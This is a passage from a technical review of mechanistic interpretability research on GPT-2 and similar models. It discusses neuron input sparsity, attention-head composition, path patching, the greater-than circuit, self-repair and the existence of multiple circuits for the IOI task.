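Larger GPT-2 models have more components, and their neurons need inputs from a larger share of the earlier ones. At this point, a last-layer neuron in GPT-2 XL has at least 13 times as many inputs as one in GPT-2 small. The larger share may be due to errors accumulating over 48 layers instead of 12, rather than to individual neurons being less selective. Either way, one can't use the 5% figure from the single-neuron tests to estimate how sparse the whole model could be and still work.

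The test is especially difficult on Qwen2.5-0.5B because its gated neurons multiply two factors and Knittel and Pfister mask the inputs to both, so an error in either factor changes the product.

### How sparse is 5%?

A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 11 × 3,072 upstream neurons and 12 × 768 upstream attention dimensions, 43,008 in total. A graph that kept 5% of these would still have about 2,150 edges leading into that one neuron. By comparison, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a circuit of about 100 neurons is enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The difference is not surprising, because that circuit covers a single behaviour, whereas Knittel and Pfister's masks have to work on all kinds of text. But the masks are sparse only in the sense that they keep a small percentage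 of connections, and a person could not read the resulting graph.

Knittel and Pfister reply that few of the selected components are active at any one time. A neuron needs only some of its upstream components (dependency sparsity), and only some of those are active on a given token (activation sparsity). If a neuron depends on 10% of upstream neurons and 5% of neurons are active, then 10% × 5% = 0.5% of upstream neurons contribute meaningfully at once. For the last layer of GPT-2 small, that would be about 170 of the 33,792 upstream neurons.

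Activation sparsity is common in transformers. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports that each input activates only a small set of an MLP layer's neurons, although different inputs activate different sets. That study mainly used networks with ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for negative inputs, so active neurons are easy to count. With GELU, most pre-activations are also negative, but the outputs are rarely exactly zero, so counting active neurons requires choosing a threshold.

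The choice of threshold can make a large difference. *Darkness Visible* (2026), a study of the last MLP layer in GPT-2 small, describes a neuron whose activation has a magnitude above 0.1 on 70.9% of tokens but exceeds 1.0 on only 11.3%.

Multiplying the two percentages also assumes that the selected neurons are active as rarely as the others. The score is higher for components that vary a lot, and a neuron that rarely fires has low variance, so the selected neurons are probably active more often than average. If they were active on 15% of tokens, the result would be 1.5% instead of 0.5%. The calculation is even less suitable for attention dimensions, because no GELU keeps them near zero. Ten percent of the 9,216 attention dimensions upstream of a last-layer neuron is about 920, and most of these could be contributing at once.

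Knittel and Pfister test the combined effect by also masking weak upstream activations. They keep only the top 15% of each layer's activations in one version and the top 5% in the other. They replace the rest with the average value of a neuron that is not firing, and compare the resulting pre-activation with the neuron's real behaviour. In the middle layer of each model, AUROC is almost the same as without this extra step.

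Differences between weak activations therefore add little to the prediction, which supports the claim that a neuron has far fewer effective inputs on a given token than its mask keeps. A graph for a single token could be much smaller than the permanent graph, which still needs all 2,150 edges because it has to cover all text, and different tokens activate different neurons.

An inactive neuron can also be informative. In the 2024 study, one neuron's input vector closely matched the non-activation of two upstream neurons. Knittel and Pfister's test preserves this signal because it replaces an inactive neuron's activation with the average non-firing value, which still distinguishes it from an active neuron. Counting only the active inputs would lose this information.

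### Sufficient inputs and necessary ones

Knittel and Pfister describe their results as evidence that the selected inputs are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. Because inputs can be correlated, a set that predicts a neuron well may not be indispensable, even though direct contributions add up when Z is fixed.

Suppose 40 upstream neurons all fire equally strongly on French text and are the only inputs to a later neuron. If we keep any ten and mask the rest, the later neuron's pre-activation still correlates perfectly with its original value, although those ten supply only a quarter of the original variation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it overdetermination when several separate mechanisms are each sufficient, and treats this as a major reason interventions can support incompatible explanations. Backup attention heads in GPT-2 raise the same problem.

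The poor results of random selection rule out the possibility that almost any set of inputs would do, but a second set might still predict the neuron's activation as well as the top 5% of components. One could test this by masking the top 5% and keeping the next 5%. If the next 5% predicted the activation almost as well, the top 5% would be one of several possible explanations.

Yavuz found alternative sets of this kind in three newer models, each with one to two billion parameters. He used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer ("Simba") above the correct one ("Scar").

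Twelve neurons have only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, he found two subsets with no neuron in common that each changed the model's preference. This shows that a group of neurons can pass a test of sufficiency even though the model doesn't need all of it. The experiments concern final answers rather than the activation of a single neuron, so they don't show how common such alternatives are among a GPT-2 neuron's inputs.

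*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found four different formulas that all fit the internal activity of a small network trained to compute the logical function XOR (true if exactly one of two inputs is true). The paper notes that researchers often write about "the circuit" for a behaviour as if there could be only one.

Knittel and Pfister also regard their percentages as upper bounds. A ranking that accounted for correlations, or chose different inputs for each token, might predict a neuron equally well with fewer components. The bounds apply only to a given level of accuracy, since reproducing a pre-activation exactly would generally require nearly all of the inputs.

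An average over a large body of text can hide serious errors on a few tokens. If masking raised the loss by 5 on one token in a thousand and changed nothing else, the average loss would rise by 0.005 and perplexity by 0.5%. The variance score makes such errors more likely, because it can miss inputs that matter only rarely. For example, masking could remove the input that makes a neuron respond to one unusual name, with little effect on perplexity. Finding such cases would require checking the masks on specific tasks or on the tokens where each neuron is most active.

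## Influence that passes through attention heads

Knittel and Pfister count each coordinate of a head's output as one input to a neuron, without tracing where its value came from. Part of that value may come from neurons at other tokens. MLP layers process each position separately, so in "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", a neuron that fires on "Alice" contributes nothing directly to any neuron at the final "to", however large the virtual weight between them. It can affect those neurons only through a head. A graph with only direct edges between neurons would split into separate pieces, one for each token.

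### Three ways into a head

An earlier component can change a head's queries, keys or values, and Elhage and colleagues call the resulting connections query, key and value composition. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) study one example of each in GPT-2 small. In the table, 4.11 means head 11 of layer 4, counting both from zero.

| Composition | Where the earlier output lies | What it changes | Example |
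|---|---|---|---|
| Query | At the token that receives the head's output | Which tokens the head attends to | Inhibition head 7.9 → mover head 9.9 |
| Key | At a token the head might attend to | How much attention that token gets | Previous-token head 4.11 → induction head 5.5 |
| Value | At a token the head attends to | What the head carries away from it | Duplicate-token head 3.0 → inhibition head 7.9 |

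The value and query examples work together in the sentence about Alice and Bob. At the second "Bob", the duplicate-token head attends to the first one and adds a signal that the name is a repeat. An inhibition head at "to" receives this signal through its values. Its output then changes the query of the mover head, which attends less to "Bob" and copies "Alice" to the output. In the key example, the previous-token head adds information about each token to the position after it, and the induction head's keys use this information.

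A neuron can take the place of the earlier head in all three cases. If a neuron with activation c and output vector **w** fires at "to", it changes the head's attention score for an earlier token with key **k** by

(c / 8Z) (W_Qᵀ**w**) · **k**

where W_Q is the head's query matrix with LayerNorm's scales and centring folded in, Z is the number LayerNorm divides by, and 8 is the usual √64. The key formula is the same with the roles exchanged. Unlike a direct contribution to a neuron, this effect depends on a second vector that the text determines, so the same neuron can raise one token's score and lower another's.

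The scores then go through softmax, whose output depends only on the differences between them. Suppose "Alice" and "Bob" have equal scores and each get half of the head's attention. If a neuron at "to" lowers the score of "Bob" by 2, attention to "Alice" rises to 88%. If it lowers both scores by 2, the head's attention doesn't change.

A component that adds to the residual stream at both tokens affects both the query and the key, which adds a term to their product. Wang proves that this term is zero whenever the query connection or the key connection is zero, so he doesn't score it separately in his map.

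### From neuron to head to neuron

Value composition is the simplest route to calculate because it is linear once the attention weights are fixed. Suppose an upstream neuron fires at "Alice" and a head at "to" gives "Alice" an attention weight of A. The head multiplies the neuron's output vector by its value matrix and then its output matrix, which together act as one 768 × 768 matrix M. It adds the result to the stream at "to", where a later neuron with input vector **r′** receives

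(cA / Z₁Z₂) (**r′** · M**w**)

Z₁ is the divisor at "Alice" before the head's layer, and Z₂ is the divisor at "to" before the later neuron's layer. The last factor is a virtual weight through the head, and it depends only on the model's weights. The attention weight A depends on the text, and if it falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the contribution becomes ten times smaller. Each additional head on a route adds another divisor that varies with the text, and Wang warns that this makes the strength of longer routes less certain.

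GPT-2 small has about 32 billion possible routes from a neuron through an attention head to a later neuron, compared with 623 million direct pairs of neurons. Wang scores the two halves of each route separately, covering about 7.3 million connections from neurons to heads (counting query, key and value) and 2.9 million from heads to neurons.

An upstream neuron and a later neuron can both couple strongly to a head without necessarily forming a strong route through it. Each head compresses the stream into 64 numbers. If the upstream neuron changes only the first number and the later neuron responds only to the second, nothing passes between them through that head. One has to calculate **r′** · M**w** for the whole route to detect this.

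The compression also makes accidental overlaps larger. Two unrelated vectors of 64 numbers typically have a cosine of about ±0.125, more than three times the ±0.036 for the full residual stream. Many of the 32 billion routes will therefore have sizeable virtual weights by chance, so counting them would require a chance baseline for each head.

### Narrow channels between heads

Merullo and colleagues first tried to find connections between heads from the weights alone using the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, which is Wang's coupling coefficient applied to two heads. The scores were mostly noise. Pairs of heads that other researchers had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than a known head paired with a random one.

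They got clearer results by splitting each head's matrix into simpler parts with the singular value decomposition. For a head in GPT-2 small, this gives

M = s₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + s₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄**u**₆₄**v**₆₄ᵀ

Each term is a component that measures how much of the input direction **v** is present and adds a multiple of the output direction **u**. The singular value s is the component's strength. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions.

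A score for the whole head averages over all these components, so it can hide one strong connection. Suppose the 64 components are equally strong. If one has a squared coupling with a later head that is ten times the chance level, and the other 63 are exactly at chance, the squared coupling of the whole head is (63 + 10) / 64 ≈ 1.14 times the chance level.

In GPT-2 small, one component of inhibition head 8.6 has a composition score with the mover head five standard deviations above the average for 8.6's components. The other inhibition heads also have one dominant component each, and the duplicate-token head has two. Merullo and colleagues conclude that these heads communicate through subspaces of one or two dimensions. They found no dominant component in the composition between the previous-token head and the induction head, so their evidence for such subspaces covers query and value composition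 but not key composition.

To test whether the model uses these channels, they set single components to zero and measured the mover head's inhibition score, which is its attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the dominant component from one inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7–14%, but removing it from head 7.3 had little effect.

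Keeping only the dominant component in each inhibition head gave a score of about 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the intact model. Keeping only the component with the largest singular value gave a score of 0.04. The direction in which a head writes most strongly is therefore not necessarily the one through which it influences a particular later head.

A component can also match a later head's input closely in the weights but have little effect on the task. One component of head 8.3 matches the mover head's input more strongly than any other head's component does, but removing it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Merullo and colleagues suspect that head 8.3 marks words that would suit the context, because it gives a noun about 35% of its attention when the noun suits the current verb and about 5% when it doesn't. When they used this component to steer the mover head, the mover head's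 average attention to the word that head 8.3 attended to rose from 9% to 12%, but the effect was inconsistent across examples.

### Selecting an item in a list

The dominant inhibition components seem to carry information about order rather than about the names. In 200 sentences, half with the correct name first and half with it second, Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of its dominant component's output direction. A negative multiple made the mover head avoid the first name, and a positive one made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. The replacement vector contained nothing from the sentence, so the mover head must have combined it with information about order already present at the names.

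Interventions on a single direction can be misleading, because they may change the output through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. As a check, Merullo and colleagues copied the signal in these directions between pairs of nearly identical sentences. This reduced the model's margin between the two names by 97.5% on average, but made it choose the other name in only 35% of cases. Earlier researchers used gradients to find the single most effective direction for this task, which achieved 111.5% and 45.1%. The channel found from the weights is therefore a major part of the mechanism, but doesn't fully determine the answer.

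They then used longer lists. Each prompt names several objects to buy and then repeats all but one in a different order, so the model has to supply the missing object. GPT-2 small gets worse at this as the list grows, and it tends to name the last object whether or not that is correct. Changing one inhibition component could direct the mover head only to the first or last object. Changing three components together, within the three-dimensional space they define, could also direct it to objects in the middle.

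Merullo and colleagues tested a grid of points in this space, with 21 values along each axis. For short lists, the space divides into wedges, and the mover head attends most to a different list position in each one. Each object added to the list adds another wedge, and at around nine or ten objects the wedges become small and start to break up.

Setting the three components to a point in the region for the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for lists of three objects. For eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The researchers used the position of the correct answer to choose the point, so these results show that the space can control which item the model retrieves, not that GPT-2 became better at solving the task. The model still fails on about half of the eight-object lists. This may be because the space becomes crowded,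 but errors elsewhere in the model could also explain it.

Pythia-160m has a similar dominant component in one of its inhibition heads, so this kind of channel is not unique to GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues did not look for neurons that use these channels. Each neuron has only one output vector, so one could compare it directly with the directions they found.

### A graph of GPT-2's heads

Wang maps the connections between all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Each of the 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head can have a query, a key and a value connection, which gives 28,512 possible connections. Wang selects 1,051 of them as unusually strong, using a procedure meant to keep false selections to at most 5%.

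In his map, the previous-token head 4.11 has the strongest key connection to each of the model's five main induction heads. Merullo and colleagues, however, did not find a dominant component between 4.11 and induction head 5.5. Both results make sense if the connection uses many directions at once, because the whole head's score would then be high without any single component standing out.

The median selected edge spans five layers, compared with four for all possible edges. About 6% of head pairs in neighbouring layers have at least one selected edge, but the share is above 11% for most distances of seven layers or more. Knittel and Pfister found the opposite tendency for neurons, which mostly depend on nearby layers. Wang compares each edge only with others of the same length, so the higher share at long distances means that more of those edges stand out from their own group. It does not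 mean that long connections are stronger than short ones. The longest edges all run from the first layers to the last, so the effect may also come from those layers rather than from distance.

Most value connections are weaker than expected by chance. In GPT-2 small, 65% of them are at least two standard deviations below the level for random directions, and 25% are at least that far above it. For key connections, 34% are that far below and 55% that far above. A typical head therefore carries forward less of what earlier heads wrote than a random matrix would. Wang finds the same pattern in all seven models he maps but does not explain why.

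An algorithm that looks for densely linked groups divides the graph into five communities. One community of 30 heads contains all five induction heads. To test this community, Wang again measured the induction gain, which is how much better the model predicts random tokens when they appear a second time. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of the gain. Ablating only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. An appendix gives 2.9% for these random sets. The next table uses the appendix figures, which cover several models.

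| Model | Heads in the community | Five induction heads | Rest of the community | Whole community | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% |

Values above 100% mean that the model predicts the repeated tokens worse than it did the first time. The most striking result is in GPT-2 Medium, where the five heads that look most like induction heads hardly matter on their own, but the community that contains them is essential. In GPT-Neo, random sets do nearly as much damage as the community, so we can conclude little about that model from the experiment.

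Wang attributes the difference between the five heads and the whole community to redundancy, with other heads able to do some of the same work. Some of the heads could also supply the induction heads with their inputs. In GPT-2 small, ablating the other 25 heads removes 72.9% of the gain even though the five induction heads remain. Losing an essential input would explain a drop this large, but losing backup heads alone would not. Wang tested only this community because he knew its function in advance, so there is no comparable evidence that the other four communities correspond to anything the model does.

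He also looked for directions that the whole model shares. He added up how strongly each direction of the stream couples to every head and embedding table, took the ten strongest, and chose the two that carry the most positional information relative to token information. Deleting these two directions from the stream at every layer of GPT-2 small removed 92.3% of the induction gain, compared with 0.2% for two random directions.

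Loss on ordinary text also rose by 1.6, so the model gave the correct token about a fifth of its previous probability on average. The two directions are therefore important for induction but not specific to it.

### Neurons that switch heads off

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it can't attend to nothing. Many heads instead give almost all their attention to the first token of the text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* proposes that this effectively switches a head off, because the vector a head adds when it attends to the first token is usually short. For the median head in the model used for this test, it is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. (The model is a GPT-2 Medium that other researchers trained from scratch, so its neurons are not those of OpenAI's version.)

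To find neurons that control this switch through the head's query, the study multiplies each neuron's output vector by the head's query matrix and takes the dot product with the first token's key. A high positive result suggests that the neuron increases attention to the first token when it fires, and a negative result suggests that the neuron reduces that attention.

The researchers then tested neuron 3594 in layer 4, which had the highest score in its layer for head 0 of layer 5. They used path ablation to delete the neuron's contribution to that head's input at the current token, leaving its other effects alone. When the neuron was active, the deletion reduced the head's attention to the first token and made its output vector longer. So the neuron suppresses the head when active. They give five more examples of neurons that switch heads on or off.

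A small change in an attention score can have a large effect. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token and 10% to the other tokens. If a neuron raises the first token's score by 2 relative to the others, their share falls to 1.5%, and the head carries nearly seven times less from them to the current token.

This is stronger evidence for an individual connection than a cosine or a correlation, because the experiment changes only what one neuron sends to one head. It doesn't show how common such neurons are, since the researchers picked high-scoring pairs. The experiment also shows that a neuron can switch a head off, which weakens every value route through that head to the current token. The sum of direct contributions can't represent this influence, and a graph would need an edge from the neuron to other edges as well as to nodes.

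### Heads that activate particular neurons

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) study the second half of a route, from a head to a neuron, in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*. They focus on next-token neurons. The output vector of each such neuron closely matches the embedding of one token, so the neuron promotes that token when it fires. In GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 neurons with the closest match in each of the last five layers. For each neuron, they found the 20 texts out of 10,000 that activated it most and calculated the dot product of each head's output with the neuron's input vector.

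They counted a head as active on a text if this value was more than two standard deviations above the average for all heads. Some heads were active on only some of a neuron's top texts, and the difference often had to do with meaning. One head activates an "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as" but not in "such as". Two different heads activate the same "number" neuron, one in phrases about rankings ("number one") and the other in phrases about phone or account numbers. GPT-2 small has similar cases, including a head that activates an "on" neuron after "and so".

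The threshold is lenient. A neuron in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large receives input from 640 heads, and if their values followed a normal curve, about 15 would pass it on each text. The evidence that a head responds to a particular context therefore depends on whether a description of that context predicts the head's activity on new texts.

Neo and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 write a description of when each head was active and then use the description to classify ten new texts. The average score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Scores were generally lower for randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. Some descriptions worked very well, but the average suggests that most heads had no simple context that GPT-4 could identify. GPT-4 also consistently failed to recognise heads that respond to repeated phrases, as induction heads do.

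Neo and colleagues also set individual heads to zero. In GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, this lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on texts where the head had been active than on texts where it had not. The difference was statistically clear but small, possibly because other heads respond to the same contexts or compensate for the missing one.

Like Wang's ablation of neurons, this measures a total effect and doesn't isolate the connection to the neuron. A head that responds to "as early" could promote "as" directly by adding a vector similar to that token's embedding. In that case, the probability would fall even if the neuron had no effect.

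## Tracing neurons in particular GPT-2 behaviours

Path patching changes a component's output along a single route and leaves its other effects alone, so it can isolate a head's effect on one particular neuron, which Neo and colleagues' ablations could not do. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used path patching to trace one behaviour from GPT-2 small's output back through its last four MLP layers, and to identify the neurons that matter most in one of those layers.

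### How path patching works

Path patching compares two inputs that differ in one respect. Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 32. They made a second version of each prompt with a start year ending in 01. Any difference between the model's activations on the two versions must come from those two digits.

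To measure the direct effect of MLP 10 on the output, one runs the model on both versions and stores what MLP 10 adds to the stream at the last token. (MLP 10 is the second to last.) If this vector is **m** for the original sentence and **m′** for the 01 version, one then repeats the original run but gives the final LayerNorm the following input:

**x** − **m** + **m′**

MLP 11 and the attention heads in its block still receive **m**, so they behave as before. Any change in the predictions is due to the direct route from MLP 10 to the output.

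Longer routes work the same way. To test the route from a head through MLP 10 to the output, one swaps the head's output only in MLP 10's input, recomputes MLP 10, and swaps the result into the final sum. For two neurons the calculation is simpler still. If the upstream neuron's activation is c on the original sentence and c′ on the 01 version, patching the direct route with Z fixed changes the downstream pre-activation by

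(c′ − c) V / Z

This is the formula for mean ablation, except that the neuron's activation on a second sentence replaces its average activation. A neuron that fires equally on both sentences will therefore appear to have no effect.

Kevin Wang and colleagues (not the Wang who made the communication map) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, in which GPT-2 has to identify "Alice" as the indirect object of "gave". The circuit they found for this indirect object identification (IOI) task contains the duplicate-token, inhibition and mover heads that Merullo and colleagues later studied. The circuit became the template for later work and is still a standard test case. Its nodes are attention heads, whereas Hanna and colleagues chose a task that depends heavily on MLP layers.

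### From the output back to the start year

Hanna and colleagues measure success as the total probability the model assigns to years after the start year, minus the total it assigns to the start year and earlier years. For GPT-2 small, this difference averages 81.7% over 10,000 sentences.

They first patched the direct path from each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers to the output, one at a time. They then looked for components that act through MLP 11 and worked backwards from there.

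| Route from the tested component | Most important components |
|---|---|
| Straight to the output | MLPs 8–11 and head 9.1 |
| Through MLP 11 | MLPs 8–10 |
| Through MLP 10 | MLPs 8 and 9 |
| Through MLP 9 | MLP 8 and head 9.1 |
| Through MLP 8 | Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 |

The heads attend from the last token to the final two digits of the start year and carry that information to the last token's position. The logit lens multiplies a component's output by the unembedding to find which tokens the output promotes. Under the logit lens, these heads promote the start year itself, such as "32". MLPs 9 and 10 then promote the years after it, and MLP 11 promotes roughly the next 50.

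MLP 8 acts mostly through the other MLPs. Patching its direct route to the output lowers the model's performance by 14%, while patching its indirect routes lowers it by 39%. For MLP 10 the direct route matters more. Patching it lowers performance by 56%, compared with 16% for the route through MLP 11.

To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues let the original sentence influence the output only through the circuit's connections and used the 01 version everywhere else. The score fell from 81.7% to 72.7%. When they did the reverse, giving the circuit the 01 version and the rest of the model the original, the score was −36.6%, because a circuit that receives "01" promotes years soon after 01, which are too early for most of the sentences.

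*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that putting corrupted activations into a normal run (noising) tests whether a component is necessary, while restoring normal activations in a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient. The greater-than circuit does well on both tests. However, the components outside it still process a sentence with the same noun, century and grammar, so the circuit is sufficient for choosing between years but perhaps not for producing a year at all. It is also necessary only as a set, so the model might be able to do without some of its components.

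The study also shows why correlations need this kind of check. Hanna and colleagues found that ablating two dimensions of the stream at MLP 8's input hardly affected performance, even though the start years lay in order along a curve when plotted in those dimensions, a pattern the MLPs could have used to tell larger numbers from smaller ones. Even removing all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' outputs lowered the score only to 64.7%.

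The circuit works for some other prompts too. With all other connections ablated, GPT-2 keeps 88.9% of its performance on sentences about price ranges. But when a sentence gives the year something ended and must be completed with the year it started, GPT-2 uses the same components and wrongly predicts a later year.

### What the neurons of MLP 10 contribute

Hanna and colleagues patched the direct path from each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons to the output. Most had almost no effect. Each of the important ones contributes something much simpler than a comparison of two numbers. The fourth most important neuron promotes late years whatever the start year is. The tenth lowers the scores of all years when the start year is in roughly the last decade of the century, where few correct answers remain. The third does nothing for start years between about 10 and 50 but has a distinct pattern for the others.

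No single neuron could compute greater-than, because its output vector is fixed. Ignoring the final LayerNorm, a neuron changes the score of year y by

c(s) × (**u**ᵧ · **w**)

where c(s) is its activation for start year s and **u**ᵧ is the unembedding vector for y. The start year affects only the first factor, so the neuron always promotes the same years in the same proportions. A neuron that promotes 50 to 99 is useful after "1745", but after "1770" it also promotes twenty years that are too early.

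Several neurons together can do better. Imagine a grid with a row for each start year and a column for each end year, containing +1 where the end year is later and −1 where it is earlier. One ideal neuron can account for at most 41% of the grid's sum of squares, two for 81% and ten for 96%. Most of the remaining error is close to the start year, where the score has to change sign from one year to the next. (This allows large negative activations, which GELU rules out, so real neurons would do somewhat worse.)

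The real neurons behave much like this. The combined output of the top ten neurons roughly matches greater-than, and the match is clearer for the top 100 or 200, with a consistent increase from the start year to the next. Hanna and colleagues judged this from heatmaps and did not say how many neurons would be enough. They confirmed that patching the top ten together has the same effect as the sum of patching each one separately, so the final LayerNorm does not make the combined output misleading.

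All of these effects are on the output. The edge from MLP 9 to MLP 10 in the circuit covers 9.4 million pairs of neurons, and Hanna and colleagues do not break it down further. We therefore know which neurons in MLP 10 help produce the answer, but not which earlier neurons activate them. The formula for patching between two neurons could give a first list of candidates for these earlier neurons, using the two runs that the study already needed.

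### Named neurons in the last MLP

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, a preprint from March, Balogh (2026) tried to describe a whole layer instead of a single behaviour. He fitted the best linear approximation to the last MLP of GPT-2 small, using 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and compared the tokens where it worked well with those where it failed. Seven neurons are active on 75–99% of the tokens that the approximation fits best, but on only 16–26% of those it fits worst. Neuron 2123 shows the opposite pattern and is active on 0.4% of the best-fitted tokens and 80.7% of the worst.

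Balogh calls the seven "consensus neurons" and neuron 2123 the "exception handler". Neuron 2123 fires on 0.5% of tokens when all seven are active and on 94.7% when none are. The layer's output vector is also 2.8 times as long when none are active. He interprets this as a routing system in which the seven neurons fire together on ordinary text, and more complex processing is triggered when they don't.

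Neuron 2123 cannot respond to the other seven neurons because they are in the same layer. The pattern must come from how the input vectors of all eight read the same residual stream. One could look for upstream components that excite the seven neurons and inhibit neuron 2123, but Balogh doesn't trace the neurons' inputs.

His April preprint, *Darkness Visible*, adds 20 exception neurons, including neuron 2123, to the seven consensus neurons and describes the resulting 27 as a readable program. It divides the 20 into a core that promotes common function words, a group that suppresses wrong candidates, and a group that detects boundaries such as paragraph breaks. About 3,040 neurons remain unexplained. The table combines the ablations from both preprints.

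| Activations set to zero | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Whole layer, all tokens | +16.9% |
| Whole layer, where none of the seven are active | +43.3% |
| Whole layer, where all seven are active | +10.1% |
| Neuron 2123 alone | less than 0.1% |
| Five core neurons, including 2123 | +0.2% |
| Ten neurons that suppress wrong candidates | +1.3% |
| Five boundary neurons | −0.3% |
| All 20 exception neurons | +2.1% |

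The activity of the seven neurons clearly predicts where the layer matters. But zeroing the whole layer doesn't show that those seven are responsible, and neither preprint ablates them as a group. Balogh accepts that neuron 2123 indicates the layer's state without controlling it, and compares it to a display that counts votes. Removing all 20 exception neurons harms the model far less than removing the layer, so most of the layer's benefit probably comes from other neurons, mainly those he leaves unexplained.

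Some of the correlations are also less remarkable than they look. Balogh reports that neuron 2123 is 93–98% mutually exclusive with each of the seven, meaning that when at least one of the two fires, the other is usually silent. Because neuron 2123 rarely fires, this figure would be high even if the neurons fired independently. For one pair, it would be 89%, compared with the actual 95.7%. Among 1,000 random groups with comparable firing rates, 220 had a higher average than the real neurons.

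None of the random groups matched the drop from 94.7% to 0.5%, and an untrained GPT-2 showed no such drop, so training evidently produced the pattern. But the random groups are a weak comparison, because Balogh had chosen the tested neurons from 3,072 for how strongly they distinguished two kinds of token.

It is unclear how well these findings replicate. The April preprint recovers the same seven neurons from a similar sample of Wikipedia text, but it reports that neuron 2123's activation exceeds 1.0 on 11.3% of tokens, compared with 6.2% in the March preprint. The March preprint finds similar structure in six of the twelve layers, while the April preprint, which looks for groups of neurons that fire together, finds it only in the last layer.

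Balogh's test on GPT-2 Medium and Large provides little evidence, because he examined neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 small. As he acknowledges, the models were trained separately, so there is no reason to expect neurons with the same number to behave alike. Neither preprint reports a replication by anyone else.

### When a later component takes over

Zeroing neuron 2123 is an unusually clean test because only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding come after it. When a neuron earlier in the model is ablated, later components can compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues called this self-repair the hydra effect in 2023. When they removed an important attention layer from a language model, another component took over its role.

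Two neurons are enough to show how this can hide a real influence. Suppose neuron A in block 3 has an activation of 1 when the text is in French. Neuron B in block 7 detects French as well, but A's output inhibits it, so B stays at 0 as long as A is active. Each adds its activation to the pre-activation of a neuron T in block 10. (For simplicity, LayerNorm does nothing here and inactive neurons output exactly zero.)

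| Intervention on French text | A | B | Pre-activation of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A but hold B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the original run, A supplies all of T's input. Removing A has no effect on T, because A no longer inhibits B, and B replaces A's contribution exactly. Removing B has no effect either, so neither neuron would seem to matter to T if we only ablated one at a time. Path patching from A to T holds B at its original value, so it correctly gives a direct influence of 1 (last row).

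Both results for A are correct, because A caused T's activation in this run and T would also have been active without A. A denoising test would start with English text, where A and B are both inactive, and show that switching on either one activates T, so each is sufficient but not necessary. If T had a higher threshold and needed both inputs, each neuron would be necessary but not sufficient alone.

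Gong and colleagues found that removing the three main mover heads in the IOI circuit raises the backup heads' direct contribution to the margin between the two names from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution rose gradually as they removed one, two and then three heads. When they removed all three but held the backups at their original outputs, the model lost a further 0.57 of its margin, which confirms that the backups' response partly restores the margin.

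The backups also respond specifically to the loss of those heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads and caused similar damage, they could no longer identify the backups by how much each remaining head's effect grew.

Their method works less well when researchers haven't already documented the backups. In 12 tests on other groups of heads and other prompts, its ranking agreed with the measured amount of repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. All of these experiments were on attention heads. Searching for backups among neurons would be much harder, since GPT-2 small has about 680 million pairs of neurons, and a backup may consist of more than one neuron.

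Self-repair is less of a problem for the greater-than study, because patching a direct route to the output doesn't change what later components compute. But when Hanna and colleagues patched the indirect routes from MLP 8 through later MLPs, those MLPs recomputed their outputs and may have compensated for part of the change.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

As with Yavuz's sets of neurons, more than one circuit can pass a test of sufficiency. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that can solve the IOI task with every other connection zeroed. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. GPT-2 produced the right name in every test sentence with either set. One set has 1,158 connections and the other has 1,289, and they share 96.

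The paper describes this overlap as close to chance. GPT-2's graph has about 32,500 connections between heads, MLP layers, the input and the output, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The real sets share twice as many but are still almost entirely different. The sets from 20 searches had only 11 connections in common. Without the penalty, the sets from 20 searches with different random starting points had only 20 in common.

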